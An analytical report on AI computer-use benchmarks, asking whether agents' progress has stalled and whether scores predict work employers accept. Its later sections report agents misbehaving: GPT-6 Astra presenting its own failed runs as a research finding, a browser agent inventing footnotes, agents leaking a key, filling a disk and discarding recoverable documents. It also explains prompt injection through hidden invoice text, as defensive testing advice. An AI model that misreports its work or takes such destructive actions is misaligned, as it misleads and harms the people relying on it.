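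## How to tell a stall from continuing progress

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's best models all scored about the same on the original OSWorld because the benchmark was saturated. Someone who followed only this benchmark might have mistaken that for a stall in computer use. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4%. On OSWorld 2.0, Steel.dev lists partial scores of 66.1% for Fable 5 and 55.7% for Opus 4.8, a gap of more than ten points, compared with 1.6 points on the original.

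The opposite mistake is to treat a low score on a harder test as a decline. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about the same time. A chart that combined scores from the two benchmarks into one line would show a steep drop in June 2026, even though only the tasks had changed.

### What would count as a stall

It helps to fix the criteria before looking at the scores, because developers publish so many results that some will support almost any conclusion. These four measures cover most of what matters for office workflows:

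| Measure | Sign of a stall | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full-completion rate on one fixed version with room left | No rise over two model generations | A rise larger than the sampling error |
| Longest tasks | No more of them completed than before | New completions among tasks that take a person over two hours |
| pass^k (success in all of k attempts) | No gain | A gain at least as large as the gain in average success |
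| Cost per finished task | No fall | A fall, with at least as many tasks completed |

A generation means a developer's next main release in the same line, such as Opus 5 after Opus 4.8. One release can disappoint because its developer focused on something else, so it takes two to suggest a stall. A best score below about 80% leaves enough room for further improvement, even if a tenth of the tasks are faulty.

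If all four measures stayed flat, computer use would have stalled. Mixed results are more likely, and they mean different things for a company:

- If partial scores rise while full completion stays flat, agents are getting further without finishing. The company gains only if someone can find and fix what is missing quickly.
- If completion and cost per finished task rise together, developers are buying the extra successes with more computing.
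- If average success rises while pass^k stays flat, the agent now sometimes succeeds at tasks it used to fail. Somebody still has to check every result.
- If completion rises only on the shorter tasks, the agent has become useful for more small jobs but no better at long ones.

An average score can hide a stall on the longest tasks. In the launch breakdown of OSWorld 2.0, no model finished any of the 17 longest tasks, yet an agent could fail all of these and still score 84% by completing the other 91. With so few long tasks, small gains may also be luck. A new model would have to finish about five of the 17 before its lead over a model that finished none was unlikely to be due to chance.

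### How large a rise has to be

If an agent completes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 at the benchmark's launch. The standard error of that score is √(0.206 × 0.794 / 108) = 0.039, or 3.9 points. The model's true success rate on tasks of this kind plausibly lies within two standard errors of the score, between about 13% and 28%.

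Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% in September, with a standard error of at most 4.7 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(3.9² + 4.7²), or 6.1 points. The rise of 21.1 points is 3.4 times that standard error, and chance alone would produce a rise that large less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The calculation rules out luck as the explanation for the rise, but the test may also have been easier. Anthropic used revised tasks, corrected grading and a different judge model for Fable 5.1. Such differences can change scores a great deal. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5's two full-completion rates at maximum effort are 13 points apart. If different conditions had also added 13 points to Fable 5.1's score, only eight points of the rise would be left, not much more than one standard error.

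Sampling error can also hide real progress, so one flat comparison on 108 tasks is weak evidence of a stall. Starting from 20.6%, a score has to rise by about 12 points before the difference exceeds two standard errors. A true improvement of five points would pass that threshold only about one time in seven.

Testers can detect smaller gains by comparing two models task by task. If a new model finishes 12 tasks that the old one failed, and fails two that the old one finished, the net gain is ten tasks, or nine points, which is inconclusive by the formula above. But if the models were equally good, each of those 14 tasks would be equally likely to go to either model, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Buyers who want to know whether an upgrade is real should ask for results on each task as well as the average.

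### OSWorld's climb

The best score on the original OSWorld rose from 12% at its launch in April 2024 to 90% in July 2026. The repair of July 2025 interrupts this record, but the verified results since then are fairly comparable. The table shows the best results up to each date in Yutori's copy of the official results:

| Up to the end of | Best single model | Best system of any kind |
|---|---|---|
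| July 2025 | 43.9% | 56.0% |
| October 2025 | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| January 2026 | 63.3% | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | 86.0% | 90.2% |

The last row runs only to 7 August. The single-model column excludes models that had extra tools for writing code.

Between October and January, the best single-model score rose by less than half a point, with more than 30 points of room left. By April it was 17 points higher than in February, so declaring a stall in February would have been wrong. Part of the pause came from which models developers submitted, since a leaderboard can stay flat when nobody has tested the newest model. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 67.1% in December as part of UiPath's agent, but the table of single models has no entry for it.

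### Gains on OSWorld 2.0

Full-completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 have risen at several companies since June. Where a later model has more than one published result at its highest effort setting, this table uses the lowest of them:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Rise in points | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 18.2% | Claude Opus 5, 31.4% | 13.2 | 2.3 |
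| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 13.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.3% | 14.3 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 15.8% | Muse Spark 1.3, 32.0% | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax | M3, 4.6% | M3.1 Flash, 26.9% | 22.3 | 4.7 |

Every rise is larger than luck would normally produce. Anthropic's rise covers two generations, since Opus 4.8 came in between. But the results don't all come from the same task release, and easier tasks could have raised every company's scores at once. MiniMax M3 also took one action at a time, while M3.1 Flash could batch actions.

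The cleanest comparison comes from Anthropic, which ran three models five times each on the same 108 tasks. Their full-completion rates were 36.1% for Fable 5, 39.6% for Opus 5 and 41.7% for Fable 5.1. With five runs per model, random variation between runs gives the difference between two models a standard error of at most about three points. The 5.6-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is nearly twice that, so Fable 5.1 is probably better on these tasks, though it is less certain that it would be better on new ones.

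Some of the gain may come from a change in safeguards rather than better computer use. Both Fable models scored zero on any task where Anthropic's safeguards intervened, and the company had adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

The comparison also starts with Fable 5, after much of the improvement had already happened. Before the August release, Anthropic published partial scores of 55.7% for Opus 4.8 and 70.6% for Opus 5. On the revised tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 5. Each gain was measured within a single release, and together they add up to about 17 points. That is good evidence of progress over the summer, at least in how much of each task the agents complete. Rerunning Opus 4.8 on the current tasks could confirm whether full completion also improved.

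### Long tasks, reliability and cost

No one has published a breakdown by task length for the newer models, so a stall on the longest workflows remains possible. Fable 5.1's 41.7% amounts to about 45 of the 108 tasks, and all of those could be among the 70 that would take a person less than 137 minutes. Without a breakdown, only a score above 65% would prove that an agent had finished some of the longer tasks.

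The evidence on reliability is mixed. Anthropic also tests its models on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that agents carry out through more than 600 tools in 32 applications. Each model attempts every task three times:

| Model | Average success | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
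| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |

The count in the last column rose by only two tasks from Opus 4.8 to the newer models. This looks like a stall in pass^3, and the test still has some room for higher scores, since Opus 4.8 solved 88% of the tasks at least once. The pass^3 score does not show that Fable 5.1 was more consistent than Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 had mixed results on only nine tasks, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8, but it also failed 20 tasks every time, compared with 13 for Opus 4.8.

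Safeguards again complicate the comparison, because they ended four of Fable 5.1's attempts. Those attempts counted as failures and could have lowered its pass^3 by up to four tasks. On tau2-bench's much harder banking tasks, pass^4 more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. So reliability has improved on at least one test where scores had plenty of room to rise, though no published pass^k result covers workflows as long as those in OSWorld 2.0.

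Cost per finished task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the full-completion rate. Calculated from the launch figures in *OSWORLD 2.0*, it was about $185 for Opus 4.7, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $351 for Opus 4.8, all with batched actions. Simular reports that its agent Sai completes 28.25% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished task. If Simular's figures are correct, the cost per finished task has fallen by more than two thirds while the completion rate has risen.

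Cost per finished task can mislead without the completion rate. MiniMax M3 already cost only $52 per finished task in June, but it finished just five of 108 tasks. The $52 doesn't include the work a company would have had to do to deal with the other 103. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives no cost for most of the newer models.

### Computer use compared with other skills

In July 2025, METR compared progress across nine benchmarks using the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In software, mathematics and science questions, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, at around two minutes, which put the field about two years behind, but they were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about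 every 20 months. METR found no clear slowdown in any field it examined.

The computer-use estimate was rough. METR had only overall OSWorld scores, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in software. It took the human times from demonstrations in the original OSWorld paper and lengthened them to allow for people's failures. It also warned that it had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields would catch up or stagnate.

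METR hasn't published a newer time horizon for computer use. Its current time-horizon page covers software and still refers readers to the 2025 study for other fields. For software, METR reports no evidence that exponential growth is slowing.

OSWorld 2.0 allows a crude update. With METR's slope of 0.6, and if every task took the median 96 minutes, the horizon would be

96 minutes × 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6)

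This gives a horizon of about 20 minutes for a full-completion rate of 20.6% and 65 minutes for 41.7%. A horizon of two minutes in March 2025 that doubled every four months would have reached 27 minutes by June 2026 and 45 by September, so the scores roughly match the 2025 trend. The estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because the tasks changed between the two scores and the launch models did worse on short tasks than this curve implies. Yuan and colleagues conclude that trends from software carry over only partly, because agents still fail many tasks that people find easy.

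### What forecasters expected

At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict AI scores for the end of the year, and Epoch AI analysed the results. The best OSWorld score was then 24.5%. Even though most of the 421 participants expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2040, their median OSWorld forecast was 60%, below the actual result of 72.6%.

How far the participants underestimated progress depends on which score is used. Agent S3 scored 72.6% with ten attempts per task, while the best verified system with one attempt scored 67.1%. The July repair had also changed the test. But the forecast was below both scores, and progress plainly did not stall. The participants did allow for surprises, since about 86% of those who gave an 80% range for OSWorld had the final score inside it.

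Participants who expected slow progress tended to think OSWorld demanded visual skills that language models lacked, while those who expected fast progress saw mostly engineering problems that more work would solve. Epoch AI thinks the worry about vision is overstated because agents can do much of OSWorld without using the screen.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made a more ambitious prediction of 65% on OSWorld by the middle of that year. The best verified score in August was 60.8%. Agent S3 passed 65% in early October with ten attempts per task, but no verified system did so with a single attempt until December.

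*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an online forum post, judged the prediction accurate but about a month late. Commenters objected that the scenario referred to the original OSWorld, before it was repaired. No simple correction can convert old scores into new ones, because the repair affected models differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36%, while the score of OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%.

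*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure combines benchmarks with other measures, such as revenue and computing power, so it doesn't isolate progress in computer use. But it shows that progress can be much slower than an aggressive forecast without having stalled.

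### The case for a slowdown

The best argument for a coming slowdown is that recent gains have required many more tokens than earlier ones. At the launch of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed about 13% of the tasks with 37,000 output tokens per task, or less than 3,000 tokens for each percentage point. The increases to Opus 4.7's 18.2% and then Opus 4.8's 20.6% took roughly 25,000 to 30,000 extra tokens per point. Much of the additional computing went into partial progress. If that pattern continued, agents would become too expensive to run long before they could finish most workflows.

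Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The most recent gains on Anthropic's fixed set of tasks were only 3.5 and 2.1 points, and its Toolathlon results barely changed. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, though this doesn't account for any help from AI in doing the research.

The token figures, however, cover models that existed in June, and a better model can complete more tasks with the same effort. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting twice, at 18.8% and 22.3%, which is about what Opus 4.8 achieved at maximum effort. A low setting on one model doesn't always use fewer tokens than a high setting on another, but it probably does when the settings are this far apart. Sai's reported cost per finished task suggests the same.

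The small recent gains also cover too short a period to establish a stall. Anthropic's three models came out within about three months, and the best single-model score on the original OSWorld once stayed flat for as long before rising by 17 points. On current evidence, the share of tasks completed in full is more likely to keep rising than to stall, but progress on the longest workflows is unproven. The case for a stall would be much stronger if Anthropic's next two model generations stayed near 42% on the same tasks at the same cost and still finished none of the longest ones.

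## Whether higher scores mean work an employer would accept

Claude Fable 5 scores well above Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0. A manager might infer that Fable 5 would also produce more expense claims and reports that a company could use as they are. That inference depends on four premises:

- The benchmark's tasks resemble the company's own work.
- The checker passes work the employer would accept and fails work the employer would reject.
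- The agent has the context it needs on the job.
- The remaining errors are harmless, or somebody can find and fix them cheaply.

Several teams have tested whether higher scores mean work an employer would accept by having people who know the work judge the finished results. They have mostly done this for documents and design, not for workflows across business applications.

### Tasks like the job

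In October 2025, two teams published tests of whether AI models' work was as good as professionals', and they got very different answers.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, collected for OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's result with a professional's and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour. Although the results were unlabelled, the experts could sometimes recognise a model by its style.

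At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Developers have since released much stronger models, so today's best would probably score higher.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly used work that clients had already paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI bought old projects from freelancers on Upwork. Each of the final 240 projects has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The average project took 29 hours, and the median price was $200. One project is a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features.

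Three evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Manus, the best agent at launch, reached 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so the agent had succeeded mainly on cheap projects.

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. A tougher standard probably doesn't explain the gap, because evaluators for the index can accept work slightly worse than the freelancer's, while the same work would lose a GDPval comparison. Missing information doesn't explain it either, because both tests supply what the agent needs.

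The main reason is probably that the kind of work differs. Evaluators for the index must be able to judge each project by viewing or listening to it in a web browser, which favours videos, 3D models and designs. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and typically produce an Office file. AI models are still much better with text than with visual work.

Brand and Burnham also point to the greater length of the freelance projects. But when the Center for AI Safety later grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Models could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. The early agents also had a one-hour limit and little of the software the projects required.

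An office that mainly needs quotes and reports should expect results closer to GDPval's. But GDPval gives the agent the files it needs, and the agent doesn't have to navigate any business applications, so the benchmark leaves out much of what makes an expense claim difficult.

Success rates differ in other collections of professional tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% in the summer of 2025. The team included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, and judged whether the result was minimally sufficient. Murray, summarizing the research for MIT's business school in *How will AI automation hit*, writes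 that AI can complete 50% to 75% of text-based tasks without edits.

At the other extreme, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Safety filters lowered both scores, and the tasks are deliberately hard. A score for "professional work" is therefore of little use to a company that hasn't seen which tasks were tested.

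### Progress on the Remote Labor Index

Scores on the index have risen quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had completed 10.

Some of the rise comes from a better set-up. In the newer runs, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. A company could buy much the same set-up, so the improvement is real for buyers, but the higher scores overstate how much the models themselves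 improved.

Even Fable 5's better work often fell short. The Center shows three of the model's projects in detail and considers none acceptable as finished work. One was a redesigned engagement ring that looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but close inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

### The employer's standard

Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring projects with detailed checklists. They found that work could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgment instead. The checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0 are also a kind of checklist. Checklists are a reasonable way to grade an invoice entry, whose value depends mostly on whether the supplier, amount and date are correct, but they are much less reliable for a presentation that a manager has to show to a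 client.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them. It adjusted the judge so that its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. It then applied the same judge to two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

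The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), but it accepted two to three times as much work as people did.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic views of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program to find out.

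The human judgments also have limits. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each result, and the team had to check every accepted project again to catch mistakes. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, partly because they accepted so few projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

On GDPval, where the results were closer, experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison with a professional's, and 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5's version. Employers presumably differ as much as these experts do, so a company whose managers have firm views on layout may reject work that another would send out unchanged.

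### Context the agent needs

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find figures in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, largely because it struggled to work out the missing details. The shorter prompts may be vaguer than a typical request at work, since graders considered 89% of the full-length ones about as clear as they would expect in practice, but plenty of managers do write one-line requests.

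In an office, people can also supply context by sending a draft back with comments. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index allows this, so these tests could understate what an agent would achieve with some help. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried this in February with Claude Opus 4.5. Ho gave the model survey results and earlier articles and asked for a new article in the same style. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Ho made about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho concluded that it would be easier to start again.

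Newer models write better, but they still don't always use their context well. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and asked it to design a chart. It included so much information that the chart no longer made its point, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. An agent given the right files therefore still has to work out what the examples have in common.

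Brand and Burnham expect AI models that score higher on tests like GDPval to be more useful in practice, but mainly for isolated tasks that a person hands to the model. People would then spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking.

### Errors an employer can live with

The chart was part of the Epoch Automation Reports, in which Epoch AI tests AI models on its own regular work. The tasks fall into five categories and include graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch AI grades the results against the rubric it would use for an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

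In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. But Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. They warn that the models may be meeting the easier items, so the remaining 35% could take more than 35% of the effort. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

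One of GPT-6 Astra's errors would be hard to tolerate in any workplace. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone would have had to check the experiment's setup to find the mistake, so a manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled.

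*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met the standard for employees.

Epoch AI has nevertheless partly automated basic chart-making in its daily work. The reports originally included this task, but Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed it from the test. If Epoch AI drops tasks once a model can do them, the 65% average covers only the work that is still too hard, and a company could automate more of its work without the score rising. The reports are therefore better evidence of which tasks remain than of what share of a job AI can do.

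A result can be worse than a professional's and still be usable. When experts reviewed the GDPval work on which GPT-5 had lost to a person, they called about half of it acceptable but weaker. They considered 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, for example because it insulted a customer or recommended fraud. Even if GPT-5 lost six comparisons in ten, fewer than 2% of all its results would be catastrophic. But an office that produced 1,000 such documents a month would have to find up to 20 catastrophic ones before they went out.

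Finding bad work takes time, which means that a model has to be good enough before it saves any. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the expert tries the model once and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert would need alone, and w the share of results that are good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39%, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That saves the expert 11% of the time. With GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, experts would have lost time.

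The break-even point is (M + R) / H, or about 28%. On work like this, an improvement from 10% to 20% is progress for the model's developer, but the company would still be better off not using the model. At 74%, the expected time falls to about 219 minutes, a saving of nearly half. The true saving could be larger, because an expert can often repair a weak result without redoing it. But the estimate also assumes that the expert notices every serious error, so it leaves out the harm from any that get through.

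Some errors also cause harm before anyone can review them. Ho's February test included the closest task in these studies to a workflow across several applications. The task was to publish a finished article from Google Docs on Epoch AI's website (through GitHub) and on the newsletter service Substack, which usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, had trouble even copying the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

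Nothing was sent out, and agents have become much better at using computers since February. But a draft with invented footnotes takes up some of a colleague's time, and publishing it embarrasses the company. Whether the error is tolerable can therefore depend on whether a person has to approve the last step.

Employers seem to tolerate AI's errors in some kinds of work. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common task was analysing data, named by 7.1%, while 5.3% named maintaining records. The survey doesn't cover how good the work is or how much people check it.

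### OSWorld 2.0 beside the Remote Labor Index

Three models have both a partial score on OSWorld 2.0, as listed by Yutori, and a recent result on the Remote Labor Index:

| Model | OSWorld 2.0 partial score | Remote Labor Index automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | 15.8% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, as one would expect if higher scores lead to more accepted work. But if the tests were unrelated, three models would still rank in the same order one time in six. With five models, the chance would be one in 120.

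Opus 4.8's rank above GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, because it completed only five more freelance projects, a difference of 2.1 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.4. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8. That lead is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, but Fable 5's larger budget may have contributed.

Models' partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 are much higher than their automation rates on the index, partly because partial scores give credit for unfinished work and clients don't. Full-completion rates are a fairer comparison, but when OSWorld 2.0 launched, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still completed tasks at no less than twice their rates on the index. A partial score also can't be converted into an automation rate by a fixed ratio, since GPT-5.5's partial score is about eight times its automation rate and Fable 5's is about four times.

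Scores on the original OSWorld are an even worse guide to whether an employer would accept the work. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 score almost the same on it, yet Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects.

A simpler explanation for the matching order could be general strength rather than skill with computers. A stronger model tends to do better on almost any test, including two that measure quite different things. But general strength doesn't settle the order among close competitors. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164 on Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities, but the two tied at 65% on Epoch AI's own work.

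A more convincing study would test perhaps a dozen models on both OSWorld 2.0 and a set of real office jobs, giving each model the same software and budget. The people who assigned the jobs would judge the results. The study could then check whether OSWorld 2.0 scores predict accepted work better than a general index does.

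## Testing an agent on a company's own workflows

A company can test an agent on its own invoices and reports without waiting for such a study. The experience of companies that already use agents shows what a trial should cover.

### How companies use agents now

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey figures cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, though not every respondent answered every question.

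In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 took 493 steps. A step in the survey may be a larger unit than a click, but companies were giving agents much shorter stretches of unsupervised work than the new benchmarks do.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of their agent's steps in advance. For example, one agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but can't change the order.

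Experts, operators or users check the results in 74% of the systems whose builders answered this question, and 52% of those systems use a model as a judge. All the interviewed teams that use a model judge combine it with human review. Typically, an expert checks the results the judge flags as doubtful and a random sample of the rest.

Formal testing is less common. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected answers, and only 39% of surveyed builders had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job. Most companies in the study therefore had not measured how much better or worse the agent was than an employee.

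The sample favours the researchers' own contacts and projects that reached a pilot, so it probably makes agents look more successful than they are. The models are also old. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives more recent figures, based on nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and Claude classified them all, so these figures are only a rough guide to office work.

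Anthropic also found that supervision changes with experience. New users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while long-standing users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for problems, which still takes time.

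### Two explanations for slow adoption

One explanation is that agents aren't reliable enough. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of builders ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top concern, while 17% ranked compliance first and 3% ranked governance first.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering. Recurring obstacles were giving the agent the right context, weak performance on the company's own material, confidentiality, and output that varies from run to run with no accepted way to certify it. At four of the companies, interviewees described experimental agents that could do more than anything the company had put into regular use.

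In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. Capability still matters in their account, since they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones.

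Anthropic's data gives some support to the organisational explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if capability were the only limit. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more independence than people give them. It has an interest in that conclusion, and extreme coding sessions are weak evidence about work in accounts departments.

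The two explanations overlap. A finance director who doesn't know how often an agent makes mistakes has good reason to hold it back, even if it is reliable. Measuring the error rate is organisational work, and some of the teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling test data. A trial can at least separate the causes. The obstacle is capability if the agent fails on the company's own cases, and the organisation if it passes but nobody will give it a login to the accounting system.

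### What a workplace adds to a benchmark

Permissions are the most obvious addition. One of the interviewed teams lets its agent write bug reports but not touch the live system, and another gives the agent the same access as the person it works for. An agent that could finish an expense claim in a benchmark might only be allowed to prepare one at work. The trial should use the permissions the agent will have at work, or it will test the agent on tasks it won't be allowed to do.

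The vendor's safety checks can also stop an agent from finishing a task. OpenAI warns that the checks on GPT-6 Astra sometimes interrupt legitimate work. ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action, but a task that a company runs through the API stops, which for the company is a failed attempt even if the model could have completed it.

About 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data, so before the trial can start, a company may need a contract that bars the model's provider from training on that data. Confidential material is also harder for the agent, because no model has learned from public text what a firm's internal project codes mean or that "the Leeds account" closed last year.

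Messages an agent reads at work can contain malicious instructions. A supplier's invoice might include a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the agent to change the bank details on file. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives its employer's instructions and the invoice's contents as one stream of text and may follow the wrong part. The messages that arrive midway through OSWorld 2.0 tasks don't test for this, because they are genuine updates that the agent should follow. A company can plant a few harmless fake instructions in its test cases and see whether the agent acts on them.

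Finally, some actions can't be undone. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a workflow of 318 actions would contain two or three. The share may well be higher in an office, where much of the work ends with a payment or an email. A benchmark resets its virtual machine after every attempt, so an agent that pays the wrong supplier in a test loses no real money.

### Harm that the score leaves out

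Some tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* have separate checks for side effects. The checks cover leaked passwords and keys, damaged documents, excessive disk use, programs left running and loosened security settings. They don't affect the score, and none of them tests for prompt injection.

In the run that got full marks despite leaking a key, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to complete a machine-learning project and publish the code on GitLab. At step 36 it displayed a settings file containing credentials and dismissed them as irrelevant to the task. At step 56 it opened a program with a planted key written into it, but used what it saw only to work out how the program ran and never treated the key as a secret. At step 391 it confirmed that all the project's files, including that program, were on GitLab.

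Another agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task. The disk filled up, which could have crashed the system.

While building a presentation, GPT-5.5 had trouble with LibreOffice and force-quit it five times, closing every open document. LibreOffice then offered to recover the lost work, but the agent chose to discard it and confirmed that choice when prompted again. Only the agent's own presentation was at stake in the test, but on a real computer the same actions might have destroyed a user's unsaved work in other documents.

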